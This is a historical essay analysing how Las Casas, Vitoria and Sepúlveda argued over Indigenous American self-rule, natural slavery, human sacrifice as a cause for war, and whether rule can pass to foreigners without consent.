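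Indigenous peoples were not in fact inferior to the Spaniards. Nothing either side reported shows that any of these peoples was born less intelligent, and what the missionaries' pupils learned is strong evidence against the idea. Their institutions differed from Spanish ones, and some were cruel, but witnesses were wrong to infer weak minds from strange customs.

### Four kinds of barbarian

Las Casas thought that much of the dispute came from using the word "barbarian" in several senses at once. In the *Apologia* he distinguished four:

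1. **Cruel people**, who throw off reason in anger or greed. The courtiers of the tyrant Theodoric, whose greed the philosopher Boethius described, were barbarians in this sense. So were the Spaniards in the Americas, who Las Casas thought had surpassed all the others.
2. **People of foreign speech**, including those whose own language has no written form. The English belonged here until Bede, an eighth-century monk, wrote on the liberal arts in English. So did the Three Wise Men, whom St John Chrysostom called barbarians and praised for their wisdom.
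3. **People without reason**, who live scattered in forests and mountains with no laws, rulers, settled marriage or trade. Las Casas suggested that the inhabitants of Barbary, in North Africa, might once have lived like this.
4. **People without the Christian faith**, however wise they may be. The Romans were barbarians in this sense for all their laws.

Las Casas holds that only people without reason are barbarians in the strict sense. Others are called barbarians because they have some fault, speak a foreign language or are not Christian, and none of these stops a people from governing itself.

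At Valladolid, Las Casas classed the peoples of the Americas as barbarians of foreign speech. In the *Apologetic History* he called them barbarians chiefly because they were not Christians, but he also counted them among people of foreign speech because they had no written language, obeyed their kings with extraordinary humility, and spoke Spanish badly. On the last point he noted that "we are as barbarian to them as they to us". Since each side could fairly call the other barbarian in this sense, the label gives neither a right to rule.

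Las Casas conceded too much about writing, since the Maya, whose country included part of his own diocese of Chiapa, had a full script. He also departed from Aquinas, who, in the commentary on the *Politics* that Gomes quotes, treated a lack of letters and a lack of reasonable laws as signs that a people was barbarous in the strict sense, meaning that it lacked reason. Las Casas kept laws as a test but moved the lack of letters to a harmless category of barbarism. Gomes credits him with extending Aquinas's thought, but here he also corrected it, which helped the peoples he was defending.

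The classification let Las Casas use Aristotle against Sepúlveda. In Book I of the *Politics*, Aristotle calls barbarians natural slaves, and Las Casas took him to mean people without reason. In Book III, Aristotle describes lawful, hereditary barbarian kingdoms whose subjects obey willingly, and Las Casas took their people to be barbarians only in speech. On this reading, a people with a lawful kingdom could not be natural slaves.

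Las Casas read Book III of the *Politics* generously. Aristotle wrote that barbarians put up with despotic rule because they are "more servile in their character" than Greeks, whereas Las Casas praised such subjects for bearing heavy burdens with virtue. Sepúlveda, who saw servility in the willing obedience of the Mexicans, was closer to Aristotle's meaning. But Aristotle still called these governments lawful, which was all Las Casas's argument required.

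### What Las Casas allowed about people without reason

Las Casas did not deny that natural slaves exist, and he accepted that people without reason should be governed by wiser ones, who could teach them to live in a human way and receive their labour in return. Aristotle had also said that the wise may hunt such people like animals. Las Casas objected that only kings and other rulers may make anyone live in a civilised way, and that even they should do it by gentle persuasion. He argued that people without reason are still made in God's image, and that Christ died for them as he did for the most learned. He concluded with "Goodbye, Aristotle", since Christ had commanded people to love their neighbours.

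This concession would have been dangerous if the kind were common, so he argued that it must be very rare:

1. Nature carries out God's plans and usually produces what is best, which is why few people are born lame or blind.
2. God takes more care over rational beings than over other creatures, so human beings without reason must be rarer than defects of other kinds.
3. People without reason cannot seek, know or love God, who wants to save everyone.
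4. The peoples of the Americas are immensely numerous. Las Casas thought that they outnumbered the rest of humanity.
5. So they cannot, as whole peoples, lack reason.

Las Casas supported the argument with Aquinas's view that God makes more of whatever is more perfect, so there are far more angels than material things. Vitoria had made the argument more briefly in 1539, saying that God and nature would not leave human beings without reason, their most conspicuous feature.

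Las Casas's own authorities make the argument less secure than it looks. Aquinas thought that a harsh climate could leave most of a country's people dim-witted, and that evil customs could make human beings "irrational and brutish". Las Casas accepted the climate theory, and in the *Apologetic History* he lists the favorable influence of the heavens and the mild weather among the causes of Indigenous peoples' intelligence. If he had thought the climate harsh, the same theory would have counted against their intelligence.

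Las Casas's view of religion raises a further problem. He believed that God had let every nation except the Jews fall into idolatry before Christ came. If God could let almost all of humanity go wrong about what matters most, it is not obvious why he could not let the people of one continent reason badly. Las Casas might have answered that idolaters who can reason can still learn the truth, whereas people without reason never could. That is a fair answer for people who have no reason at all, but it does not rule out a nation of people who reason rather badly, which was all Sepúlveda needed.

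A reader who doesn't share Las Casas's faith can still accept a weaker version of the argument. Humans normally have the capacity to reason, and the claim that many millions of people lack it is so unlikely from the start that travellers' tales could never establish it.

Pope Paul III had already argued from God's plan in the bull *Sublimis Deus*, which *Todas las gentes del mundo son hombres* (Maestre Sánchez, 2004) dates to 2 June 1537. Paul reasoned that because Christ told the apostles to teach all nations, all nations must be able to receive the faith. He declared that the peoples of the Americas were truly human, and that nobody should deprive them of their liberty or property even if they were not Christians.

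The bull supports Indigenous ownership more strongly than self-rule. Sepúlveda wanted to convert these peoples, so he too believed that they could receive the faith. He could accept the pope's premise and still deny that they were fit to govern. Maestre Sánchez groups the bull with Alexander VI's grants, as documents that secured Castile's presence in the Americas and presupposed that the inhabitants would submit peacefully. That fits the bull's terms, since Paul III protected the inhabitants' liberty and goods but did not rule on whether Indigenous princes should keep their thrones.

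### Spain before the Romans

Las Casas then turned the charge of barbarism on Spain. In his eighth reply he quoted the Roman historian Pompeius Trogus, who wrote that Augustus had conquered the Spaniards, "this barbarous and savage people", and brought them by laws to a more civilised life. In the *Apologia*, translated into English as *In Defense of the Indians* (1974), Las Casas asked Sepúlveda whether the Roman war was just because it freed the Spaniards from barbarism, whether the Spaniards acted unjustly in defending themselves, and whether the Romans could have shared them out by the head, men and women alike, and sent them to the gold and silver mines. He also asked whether Sepúlveda would have let St James, the apostle whom legend sent to Spain, convert the people of Córdoba, Sepúlveda's home region, in that way.

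Sepúlveda could answer that the Roman war on Spain was just, because he held, according to Las Casas's summary, that the Romans had justly subdued other nations and that God had wished it. He could also point to the conquest's results, since the Senecas and Lucan, whom he cited as proof of Spanish talent, came from Roman Spain. But he would then have to give up his claim that the Indians were inferior by nature. If the Spaniards' ancestors were savages and their descendants were philosophers, savagery cannot be a permanent trait of a people, and the Mexicans might produce philosophers too.

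The question about the mines was harder for Sepúlveda because he had defended encomiendas. He could have separated conquest from forced labour, as he separated a prince's rule from the sins of the prince's officials. Las Casas's readers would then have had to ask why a good conquest of Mexico needed the encomienda, which nobody would have wanted in Córdoba.

### The project of the *Apologética historia*

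In the *Apologetic History* (*Apologética historia sumaria*), an enormous early work of comparative ethnology, Las Casas tried to settle the factual question. Columbia College dates the book to 1527, but in it he praises the institutions of Peru, which the Spaniards did not conquer until the 1530s, and calls himself a former bishop, so he must have written at least part of it much later.

Las Casas wrote the *Apologética historia sumaria* to answer people who said that the peoples of the Americas lacked the reason to govern themselves. In his view, they had inferred this only from finding them "gentle, patient and humble". He first argues that these peoples' climate, bodily build, diet, temperance and calm passions favoured intelligence. He then presents the works they had produced as evidence of that intelligence. He concludes that they had the three kinds of prudence in the Aristotelian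 tradition, by which people rule themselves, their households and their cities.

Las Casas's comparisons with ancient and European nations are more persuasive than his argument from climate. He reports that the rulers of Peru kept a careful census, filled storehouses for armies and lean years, and ordered their governors to support widows, orphans and the poor from royal revenue. He says their soldiers did not dare touch fruit hanging over a wall. He had seen stretches of the Roman road between Spain and Italy and thought it crude beside the Peruvian highways, one of which ran for at least six hundred leagues. He also judged that these peoples had a better idea of God than the Greeks and Romans, because they had chosen virtuous men as gods while the ancients had worshipped criminals.

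Las Casas never reached Peru, so he relied on other people's accounts and chose those that supported his case. Sepúlveda could have read Peru's census and storehouses as signs that its people lived at their rulers' command. Still, even if half the praise in his work were exaggerated, Las Casas would have refuted the claim that these peoples had no government, because feeding armies along hundreds of leagues of road requires one.

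By ranking Indigenous peoples against the Greeks and Romans, Las Casas accepted that rank was worth arguing about. This was risky, because a people that had built no highways and kept no census might seem, by that measure, to deserve less protection.

### Las Casas's "even if"

Las Casas did not leave the matter there. Like Vitoria, who held that even stupid peoples would keep their dominium, he argued that the wars would be unjust if the allegation were true:

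1. Suppose that these peoples had no keenness of mind or artistic ability.
2. Natural law obliges people to do many things that nobody may force them to do, such as to embrace virtue, to imitate good men, and to accept the faith once someone has preached it properly.
3. Nobody punishes a person merely for being sunk in vice, unless he is rebellious or harms others.
4. So even a truly wise man does an injustice to an ignorant barbarian if he forces him to submit.

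This argument targets the weak point in Sepúlveda's case, the move from "they ought to obey" to "we may make them". The third premise is false as a general statement, since Castilian courts punished plenty of people whose sins harmed nobody else. It is much more plausible when limited to outsiders. Las Casas made that limit clear in his ninth reply, where he answered Sepúlveda's comparisons with a delirious patient and a badly behaved boy. Augustine had used the comparison for heretics, whom the Church could compel because baptism had made them its subjects. The peoples of the Americas had never been baptised, so neither the Church nor Castile had a parent's authority over them.

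In the *Apologetic History*, Las Casas also drew the distinction between capacity and title that Vitoria had relied on. He wrote that being fit to govern concerns aptitude "and not the act of governing itself", since otherwise every king would be the slave of any wise man in his kingdom.

### What rests on fact and what on principle

The allegation of inferiority can be false, or true to different degrees, and the arguments do not protect everyone equally. A people might be less wise than the Spaniards but still able to run its own affairs, or it might have nobody who could govern. The table separates these cases. It leaves out wrongs that a people might commit, since those could justify war against a highly capable nation too.

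| Claim | Vitoria's basis | Las Casas's basis | If the people were only less wise | If nobody among them could govern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private ownership | Both: they use reason, and a weak mind does not cancel ownership | Both: they trade and make contracts, and nobody may plunder even the ignorant | Survives for both men | Survives for Vitoria, as a ward's property does. Las Casas forbids plunder and cruelty but lets such people work for masters |
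| Public rule | Both, but the principle alone shows only that wisdom gives no title | Both: they have lawful kingdoms, and the wise may not force others to submit | Survives for Las Casas. Vitoria leaves room for doubt if they come close to incapacity | Lost in practice for both men, since others would govern |
| Immunity from war | Principle: only a wrong justifies war | Mainly principle: a duty to follow the wise is not enforceable by outsiders | Survives for both men | Survives for Vitoria. Las Casas rejects hunting such people and wants rulers to persuade them gently |
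| Immunity from guardianship | Fact: they can run a state | Mainly fact, with a principle that protects the merely ignorant | Survives for Las Casas. Vitoria leaves it open | Lost for both men |

The claims about war need the least evidence. Someone who had never met an Indigenous person and believed everything Oviedo wrote would still have had to agree that being stupid wrongs nobody. These claims were therefore the safest basis for opposing Sepúlveda, whose question at Valladolid was about war.

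The case against guardianship depends most on whether these peoples could in fact govern themselves. Neither Vitoria nor Las Casas had a principle that would protect a people with no one able to govern from being ruled by guardians, and probably no one should want one, because abandoning such a people would be cruel. Cano, who denied that charity ever gives a power to coerce, tried to supply such a principle, but his argument is more convincing against a conqueror than against someone who finds a people unable to look after themselves. Las Casas also made an exception unrelated to intelligence. He denied that these peoples had to be ruled by others, "except to be taught about the Catholic faith". So even a people whose laws and highways fully satisfied him could be placed under some form of Christian supervision.

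Public rule and immunity from guardianship required only that some of these peoples could govern and were doing so when the Spaniards arrived. They did not have to equal the Greeks, or even the Spaniards. Vitoria's short list establishes that they could and did govern, and Las Casas's comparisons go far beyond what the argument required. Sepúlveda admitted it too, because he described Mexican kings who held elections, assigned land and collected taxes. He thought this government servile and bad, but he did not deny that it existed.

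Much of the dispute about facts was therefore about a principle. The two sides agreed that Mexico had a government, but disagreed about whether a government must be good by Spanish standards before outsiders have to respect it. More evidence about Mexico could not settle that question. If a people lost its right to self-rule by governing badly, Las Casas would have had to prove to judges from the conquering country that each new people the Spaniards met governed well.

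Las Casas and Vitoria still had good reasons to argue about the facts. An official who rejected their principles might be persuaded by evidence of Indigenous roads or law codes, and a settler who believed his labourers were half-animal was likely to treat them accordingly. Both men allowed one exception, the care of people who cannot govern themselves, and the facts also determined whether it applied in the Americas.

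However, proving that these peoples could reason also left them open to blame for their actions, and at Valladolid Sepúlveda placed their crimes ahead of their supposed stupidity.

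## Do human sacrifice and other crimes forfeit self-rule?

Sepúlveda argued that the crimes he alleged against the peoples of the Americas justified war for two reasons, to punish the offenders and to rescue their victims. Human sacrifice was part of both arguments, so writers on both sides easily conflated them.

Only a judge with authority over a criminal may punish him, but anyone able to help may rescue his victim. If a miller is about to kill his son, any passer-by may hold him back, and may hit him if necessary. If the miller killed his son last year, the passer-by may not hang him for it, even if the miller is certainly guilty. Rescue justifies force only against crimes with victims, and only until the victims are safe.

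### Punishing sins against nature

The argument for punishment was three centuries old. Innocent IV, a thirteenth-century pope and canon lawyer, held that the pope can punish gentiles who break natural law, since they have no other law. God had punished Sodom, and Innocent reasoned that the pope, as Christ's vicar, could do the same. Later writers agreed, but excluded sins against rules known only from Scripture. They thought nobody could clearly show an unbeliever that those sins were wrong, whereas reason alone could show him that cannibalism and incest were.

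Vitoria denied that Christian princes could punish or restrain such sins, even with the pope's authorisation, because the pope had no authority over unbelievers to pass on. He added a dilemma:

1. Either these peoples are bound to accept the pope's punishment or they are not.
2. If they are not, he cannot impose it.
3. If they are, they must recognise him as their lord and lawgiver, and refusing to do so would be a just cause of war.
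4. But the defenders of punishment admit that this refusal is not a just cause of war.
5. So the pope cannot punish them.

Vitoria also asked which sins the canonists meant. If they meant every breach of natural law, then fornication would be enough to start a war, yet St Paul had refused to judge fornicators outside the Church. If they meant only the acts that theologians called unnatural, such as sex between men, they would also have to include homicide and blasphemy, which are just as grave. Every Christian kingdom had plenty of such sinners, and if rulers lost their lands because of these sins, there would be "daily changes of kingdoms". Christians were also guiltier, since they knew the acts were sins.

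Sepúlveda answered the point about kingdoms by judging a nation by its public customs. Every nation has thieves, but few make theft a public institution. In the excerpts from Columbia College, he also cites the many wars that Greeks and Romans fought to punish crimes that had gone unpunished, and he took the approval these wars received for a law of nature. His test is better than the canonists', although it would also have counted against Castile, where towns licensed brothels. But it only identifies the nations that deserve punishment, so he still had to show who may punish them.

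Sepúlveda cited God's order that the Israelites destroy the seven nations of Canaan as evidence that believers could make war on idolaters. In Deuteronomy, God also told the Israelites to offer peace to distant cities before attacking them. Sepúlveda inferred that they could subdue idolaters elsewhere without exterminating them, because those peoples' sins were less deeply rooted.

In his first reply, which Glanville and colleagues translate, Las Casas accepted that God had destroyed the Canaanites partly for their idolatry. But he argued that God gave that order against those nations alone, and that an order against particular people leaves the general rule in force for everyone else. He pointed out that Deuteronomy forbids the Israelites to abhor an Egyptian, though he thought Egypt was the source of all idolatry. He also cited medieval commentators who held that the Israelites could fight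 peoples outside the Promised Land only if those peoples had harmed them. Vitoria had read the history in much the same way, noting that some of Israel's neighbors sacrificed their own sons and daughters and that Israel never took anyone's land for that reason.

Las Casas also shared Vitoria's view that nobody may punish people outside his jurisdiction. A magistrate who may hang murderers in Seville may not send soldiers to Lisbon to hang a man for a murder committed there, even if the Portuguese courts have let him off. If the sacrificers offend God, Las Casas wrote, "he alone will punish" them.

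However, when a ruler orders the killing himself, no court in his own country is likely to punish him. That is a good reason to want a court above rulers, but it does not give the king of Castile the authority to judge them. The need to rescue future victims is a better argument for intervention than the need to punish past killings.

### Rescuing the victims

Vitoria accepted rescue as the fifth of his lawful titles:

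1. God has made everyone responsible for his neighbours, and the peoples of the Americas are the Spaniards' neighbours.
2. So anyone may defend innocent people from an unjust death, and princes especially should.
3. Some rulers or laws in the Americas have innocent people sacrificed, or killed to be eaten.
4. So the Spaniards may make them stop, without needing the pope's authority.
5. If they refuse, the Spaniards may make war on them, and may replace their rulers if nothing else will end the killing.

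Vitoria had already discussed cannibalism and human sacrifice in *On Dietary Laws, or Self-Restraint*, a relectio that illness delayed from 1537 to early 1538. Araújo (2024), in *Direito natural, antropofagia e guerra justa na História do Direito Internacional*, sets out the argument from the relectio and a surviving fragment. There too, Vitoria denied that a breach of natural law is enough to justify war, but he allowed war against cannibals on three other grounds. They kill unwilling innocents, they kill willing ones who have no power to give up their right to life, and they dishonour the dead. Araújo notes that only the last ground concerns cannibalism itself, since it would apply even if the person eaten was a justly executed criminal. Vitoria left it out of his account of the fifth title in 1539, which was an improvement, because a war over the treatment of corpses would hardly meet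 his own requirement that war be proportionate.

According to *Defending Empire*, Vitoria treated human sacrifice differently from adultery in a Christian state because Christian laws forbade adultery, whereas the laws of some Indigenous peoples required sacrifice. The rulers were using the law to harm their own subjects, and Pagden thinks this, rather than the gruesomeness of the rites, allowed outsiders to intervene. Sepúlveda drew nearly the same line with his test of public customs, but he used it to identify guilty nations, whereas Vitoria used his to identify people whose own rulers would not protect them.

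Vitoria then blurred his own distinction. In the passage on rescue, he agreed with Innocent IV that sins against nature may be punished, although he had rejected Innocent's argument earlier in the lecture. He may have meant only that Innocent's conclusion holds when the sin kills someone. Even so, the fifth title allows the Spaniards only to stop a crime. Any right to punish it would have to come from his separate rule that a prince fighting a just war becomes the judge of his enemies.

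Vitoria also called it "immaterial" that all the inhabitants might agree to the sacrifices and not want the Spaniards as their champions, because they had no right to consign themselves or their children to death. According to Pagden, the underlying reason is that a person's body belongs to God, so nobody has dominium over his own. The claim about children doesn't need this theology, since few people think that a father may give away his son's life. Adult volunteers are a harder case, because Christians honoured martyrs who went willingly to their deaths. Vitoria could answer that a martyr accepts death to avoid sinning and does not ask anyone to kill him.

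But the passage conflates two kinds of refusal. A man may be unable to consent to his own death and still be entitled to refuse a foreign governor. If a whole people rejects Spanish help, that doesn't make the sacrifices lawful, but it suggests a rescue would take a great deal of force.

### Twenty thousand a year, or not even fifty

Sepúlveda defended the war in Mexico by claiming that it had saved 600,000 lives. He said that the inhabitants had sacrificed more than 20,000 people every year before the conquest, which had taken place thirty years earlier.

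In his eleventh reply, which Glanville and colleagues translate, Las Casas answered that the Mexicans had not sacrificed a hundred people a year, "nor even fifty", because otherwise the Spaniards would not have found the country so full of people. This is a poor argument, since a country of ten million could lose 20,000 people a year, one in every five hundred, without emptying. He also doubted the figure, with better reason, because he thought it came from conquerors who needed to excuse what they had done.

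Historians can't confirm either number. According to Carman, scholars tend to agree that the peoples of ancient Mexico and its neighbours practised human sacrifice on a large scale, but they avoid giving even rough estimates. He quotes Nigel Davies, who thought it "almost impossible" to calculate even an approximate figure for the Aztecs. Dodds Pennock (2012), in *Mass Murder or Religious Homicide*, assesses the sources for the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, and calls the practice one of the most sensationalised cases of mass killing in history. The Spanish chroniclers had reasons to exaggerate, since the conquerors wanted to justify the conquest and the friars wanted to discredit the old religion.

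*Deconstructing the Aztec human sacrifice* goes further, arguing that colonial writers misdescribed other killings, funeral customs and ritual bloodletting as human sacrifice. It compares their charges with witchcraft accusations in Europe. But if most scholars are right about the scale, Las Casas's figure of fifty is far too low. Sepúlveda's 20,000 remains unproven and may be far too high.

Las Casas compared the victims of sacrifice with the twenty million people who he said had died since the Spaniards came. Modern estimates of the population of the Americas in 1492 run from under ten million to more than a hundred million, and many scholars now favour fifty or sixty million. Most scholars agree that the great majority of the population was gone by the middle of the seventeenth century. If the middle estimates are right, twenty million deaths by 1551 is quite possible. But Las Casas wrote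 as though the Spaniards had butchered them all, whereas historians attribute most of the deaths to smallpox, measles and other diseases from across the Atlantic, which war, hunger and forced labour made deadlier.

The two totals also cover different places, since Sepúlveda counted lives in Mexico and Las Casas counted the dead of all the Spanish Indies.

### War as the lesser evil

Las Casas's argument from the numbers does not need them to be exact:

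1. Of two evils, people must choose the lesser.
2. A war to save the victims of sacrifice would kill more innocent people than the sacrifices do.
3. So nobody may fight such a war.

Even at Sepúlveda's rate, a conquest that killed a million people would have to prevent sacrifices for fifty years to save as many people as it killed. At fifty victims a year, it would take twenty thousand years.

The epidemics make the second premise harder to establish. Peaceful merchants and friars would have brought smallpox to Mexico too, so Las Casas could not fairly blame the war for every death. He could count only the deaths beyond those that peaceful contact would have caused. Nobody can measure that number closely, but it includes the people who died in the fighting and many of those who died in the forced labour that the conquest made possible.

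Sepúlveda replied that the innocent people who die in a just war die by accident, and that a prince with good intentions does not sin by causing their deaths. Las Casas accepted this only where the prince has no other way to win. A commander may storm a fortress with children inside if he cannot otherwise end the war. If he could have won without storming it, their deaths are not accidental, and everyone responsible must make reparation for the harm. Las Casas thought that preaching alone could end human sacrifice, so war was never necessary to stop it. War would also kill children, women and labourers who had taken no part in the sacrifices, and others who had taken part only because their princes and priests had ordered it.

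Las Casas was less consistent about how quickly preaching would work. In the eleventh reply, he wrote that it could end the sacrifices "most readily", but in the *Defense* he wrote that nobody could persuade these peoples to give up the practice quickly or in a few words. If persuasion took years, the priests would go on killing people in the meantime, and he should have counted those victims when he compared preaching with conquest. They would probably still have been fewer than the people killed in a conquest. But a small raid that freed some captives and killed no innocent people would pass his test.

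### Honest error

Las Casas's boldest claim was that the sacrificers might be honestly mistaken. He argued that natural reason could lead people to human sacrifice:

1. All nations know by nature that God exists and that they owe him more than they can repay.
2. Reason teaches people to thank God with the most precious thing they have.
3. Nothing in nature is more precious than a human life.
4. So people without Christian teaching can reasonably conclude that they should sacrifice human beings to the god they believe in.

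Las Casas supported this from the Bible. When God stopped Abraham from killing Isaac, Vitoria took it as a sign that such sacrifices displeased God. Las Casas replied that God would not have ordered the sacrifice unless he was owed Isaac's life, and that he stopped Abraham out of mercy. Las Casas also cited Jephthah, an Israelite leader who sacrificed his daughter to keep a vow, and whom the Epistle to the Hebrews still lists among the saints.

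Las Casas added that almost every ancient people had sacrificed humans, including the Romans, the Gauls and the inhabitants of Spain. Carman cites the historian Rives, who thinks the ancient sources exaggerate, since human sacrifice was not a regular part of Greek or Roman religion in historical times.

Las Casas called the error "probable", meaning that the people a society considers wisest accept it, even though true reason condemns it. Nobody could expect a Mexican farmer to check his priests' teaching with foreign scholars, and the farmer had no reason to believe a preacher who arrived with robbers and killers. Las Casas concluded that no human judge could justly punish such people.

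Las Casas also claimed that native peoples had a duty to defend their religion. Aquinas had taught that a mistaken conscience still binds. A man convinced that God commands him to sleep with another man's wife sins if he refuses, although he also sins if he obeys. Las Casas reasoned that everyone must honour God above his own life, so people who take their gods for the true God must defend them to the death. If Spaniards came to smash the temples, the inhabitants would sin by letting them. Sepúlveda objected that people who may defend their idols must also be free from sin in worshipping them. Las Casas denied this, holding that idolaters offend God whether they defend their idols or abandon them while still believing in them, and that only God can judge this dilemma.

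Vitoria had used part of this argument. In the relectio of 1538, as Araújo reports, he said that nobody could clearly convince these peoples that they were doing wrong, so nobody could condemn or punish them for the sin. But he allowed Christian princes to defend the victims. Las Casas went further and held that neither human sacrifice nor cannibalism gave anyone a just cause for war.

### Does this excuse killing?

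*In Defense of Human Sacrifice*, a short commentary in First Things, takes Las Casas to mean that human sacrifice was an error but not an atrocity. His contemporaries were uneasy too. Carman finds that Soto seems reluctant to convey Las Casas's more radical claims in his summary for the judges, and Sepúlveda complained that Soto had seen the bad doctrine and touched it up.

Las Casas insisted that he was not excusing the sacrificers before God. Excusing someone also does not mean approving of what he did. A doctor who bled a patient to death when every medical authority of his time recommended bleeding may deserve no punishment, though he still killed the patient. Las Casas's reasoning is sound up to this point, and it is enough to defeat the argument for punishment, because a just penalty requires guilt.

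He went further with victims who did not want to die. He argued that everyone owes God more than his life, so the victims gave only what they owed, and people without Christian teaching could judge that the victims were not harmed. He also argued that a citizen is part of the state and must die for it if necessary, so a legislator who believes that the gods will save the state in return for human victims can order some of its people to be killed.

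Neither argument justifies the killing. Suppose Pedro owes Juan money, and a stranger wrongly believes Juan has sent him to collect it by force. The stranger may deserve no punishment, but Pedro may still fight him off, and Pedro's neighbours may help. In the same way, a man may owe God his life without owing it to a priest. The argument about citizens also does not apply to the captives from other states whom the Mexicans sacrificed, because they owed Mexico nothing.

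Honest error therefore protects the sacrificers from punishment but does not take away the victims' claim to help. Las Casas's better argument against a war of rescue is that it would kill too many people.

### What a rescuer may take

Vitoria's fifth title could still justify conquest, but in fewer cases than Sepúlveda needed. It applies only to peoples who kill the innocent, so evidence of sacrifice in Mexico gives Spain no claim to an island where nobody practised it. Stopping such killings does not entitle the rescuer to the killers' property, and *Defending Empire* adds that an intervention for the good of the victims should end once it has succeeded, so it cannot justify colonisation.

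But the limits are loose. Vitoria did not restrict rescue to cases in which someone is being taken to his death, so the Spaniards could make war to end a custom without knowing of any particular victim. Beyond human sacrifice and cannibalism, he did not explain what counted as a tyrannical law. Pagden reports that Francisco Suárez, a later Jesuit theologian of the School, extended the argument to justify war against Henry VIII of England, on the grounds that Henry had harmed his own people by breaking with Rome. And the rescuer, like the guardian, would judge his own case.

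Applied evenly, the title could also have justified war against the Spaniards, though Vitoria did not draw this conclusion. It depends on duties between neighbours, and Pagden notes that a non-Christian ruler could invoke it just as a Christian one could. If the reports of massacres that troubled Vitoria were true, an Indigenous prince could have made war on the settlers to protect the next village, and could have removed their governor if nothing else stopped the killing.

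Vitoria also failed to explain why the Spaniards, rather than the people they had just rescued, should choose the next ruler. On his own account, rulers receive their authority from the community. If a king loses his throne for sacrificing his subjects, that authority should return to the subjects, many of whom had no part in the crime. Yet he allowed the Spaniards to set up "a new sovereignty" over them.

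## Can rule pass to outsiders without consent?

A prince cannot sell his country to foreigners the way a farmer can sell a field without asking his neighbours, because the prince's authority came from the community. A people's self-rule can pass lawfully to foreigners only if someone agrees to it, but it is hard to say whose agreement is needed. Vitoria discussed the question twice, once among the titles he rejected and once among those he accepted.

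Vitoria rejected the claim that Indigenous people had chosen Spanish rule. Defenders of this claim cited reports that Spaniards had told Indigenous people the king had sent them for their good, and that the people had replied that they were content to have him as lord. They also quoted a Roman rule that the law should give effect to an owner's wish to transfer his property. Vitoria answered that fear and ignorance invalidate a choice, and that both were plainly present when armed men put the question to a timid crowd that may not have understood it.

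Vitoria also argued that, even if nobody had been afraid, the people could not take a new lord without a reasonable cause, because this would harm the lords they had, and the lords could not appoint a new prince without the people's agreement. So public dominium, unlike the farmer's field, has two parties with a claim in it. Cortés had reported that Moctezuma, the ruler of Mexico, accepted Charles V as his lord while the Spaniards were holding him prisoner. On Vitoria's account, this gave Charles no right to rule, because Moctezuma was not free and, even if he had been, could not have transferred rule without his people's agreement.

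Vitoria accepted true choice as a legitimate title to rule. If rulers and people alike saw that the Spaniards governed prudently and humanely, and freely accepted the Spanish king, he would become their lawful sovereign. Vitoria then relaxed this condition, arguing that a state can appoint whomever it likes and that the consent of the majority is enough, because people seldom all agree and requiring unanimity would prevent any action for the common good. If most people in a city or province were Christians and wanted a Christian prince for the sake of the faith and the common good, they could elect one for everybody and dismiss their unbelieving rulers.

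### A divided city

Suppose an Indigenous city has a thousand households. Friars have baptised six hundred of them without threats, and these vote to replace their unbelieving prince with Charles V, while the other four hundred vote against. By Vitoria's rule, Charles becomes lord of the whole city. The four hundred keep their houses and fields, since a vote about who governs does not transfer property, but they lose the self-rule they had shared with their neighbours.

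Vitoria's reason for majority rule works well for ordinary decisions. A city that needed unanimity could never repair its walls or choose a prince's successor. But the losers of such a vote can try again next year, whereas a city that gives itself to a foreign king may lose the power to decide. Vitoria did not say whether the thousand households could later dismiss Charles. His precedent was the Franks, who deposed their king Childeric in favour of Pepin with Pope Zacharias's approval. It doesn't show that a majority can transfer a people to a foreign king, because Pepin was himself a Frank and the Franks kept their independence.

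The outcome also depends on where one draws the boundary. If the city belongs to a province of ten thousand households, most of them unbaptised, Charles has a majority in the city but the prince has one in the province. Vitoria allowed either a city or a province to choose. By the same rule, a Castilian town could have joined Portugal by majority vote. He would probably have replied that the town was only part of a larger state, but the same would be true of many towns in Mexico.

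Conquerors might also create the majority themselves by forcing baptisms. Vitoria held that the pope could give converts a Christian ruler even if Spaniards had converted them by threats. When he discussed election, he required a free choice of king, but he did not say that the baptisms that produced the majority had to be free too.

### Las Casas on free peoples

Las Casas gave self-rule a firmer basis. His *Principios para defender la justicia de los indios*, a short Latin treatise usually known as the *Principia quaedam*, remarks that nobody in Europe had heard of the American peoples fifty-three years earlier. Counting from 1492, this suggests that he wrote it about 1545, though he had it printed only with his Seville treatises of the early 1550s. The argument runs as follows:

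1. All human beings are born free. Anyone who claims that a person, a piece of land or a people is subject to him must prove it.
2. People are social by nature and cannot live together unless someone looks after the common good. So government is natural.
3. Rulers received their authority from the people who elected them. Rule that began in any other way is tyrannical, unless God specially ordered it.
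4. Natural law and the law of nations are common to believers and unbelievers, so unbelievers have lawful rulers too.
5. So peoples with their own lands and kingdoms are free and have no superior outside them, whatever their religion. Their rulers have as much power at home as the emperor has in his empire.
6. So nobody may take this rule from them without a lawful cause.

The first premise, that people are presumed free, protects the conquered better than Vitoria's rule that whoever peaceably possesses something counts as its owner. The Spaniards could have tried to use Vitoria's rule themselves after holding Mexico peaceably for a few generations. The presumption of freedom would not have helped them, because it always puts the burden of proof on the person claiming to be someone's lord.

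Las Casas supported the second premise with Aristotle's claim that nature makes some people fit to govern and others fit to obey. But he said that people had chosen their rulers by agreement, so for him, as for Vitoria, fitness alone gave no right to command. He noted that the people had consented even in Israel, where God picked the kings. He also argued that deposing a lawful ruler wrongs the ruler's subjects, because they have an interest in being governed by someone from their own country.

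*Ser libres bajo el poder del rey*, a study of Las Casas's political language, finds that he took the idea that power originates with the people from the most conventional sources of his time. Applying it to the emperor's newest subjects was unusual. In *De regia potestate* ("On Royal Power"), published in Frankfurt in 1571, five years after his death, Las Casas argued that a king has jurisdiction over his subjects but does not own them, so he cannot hand them to another lord without their consent. Plaquevent (2024), in *Bartolomé de las Casas, De regia potestate (1571)*, connects the book with the dispute over whether the Crown should make encomiendas perpetual. Las Casas also wrote in it that all people, lands and things were free from the beginning of the human race, a sentence that *Bartolomé de las Casas* (2019), a Mexican study of his idea of liberty, uses as its motto.

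In an earlier treatise, quoted by Méndez Alonzo in *Between Thomism and Roman Civil Law*, Las Casas had also compared kings with fathers. He argued that a father's authority rests on nature and does not need his son's consent, whereas a king's rests on the voluntary consent of his subjects. The Spaniards could not claim a father's authority over Indigenous peoples, so they could rule only if those peoples chose them.

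Las Casas also rejected Vitoria's view that a majority could accept a foreign king on behalf of everyone. He started from a maxim of Roman law that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. According to Méndez Alonzo, Las Casas distinguished rights that a group holds as a body, for which a majority is enough, from rights that its members hold as individuals. Because accepting a foreign king affects each person's liberty, he held that the whole population must be called to consent and that a majority cannot give away the liberty of those who refuse.

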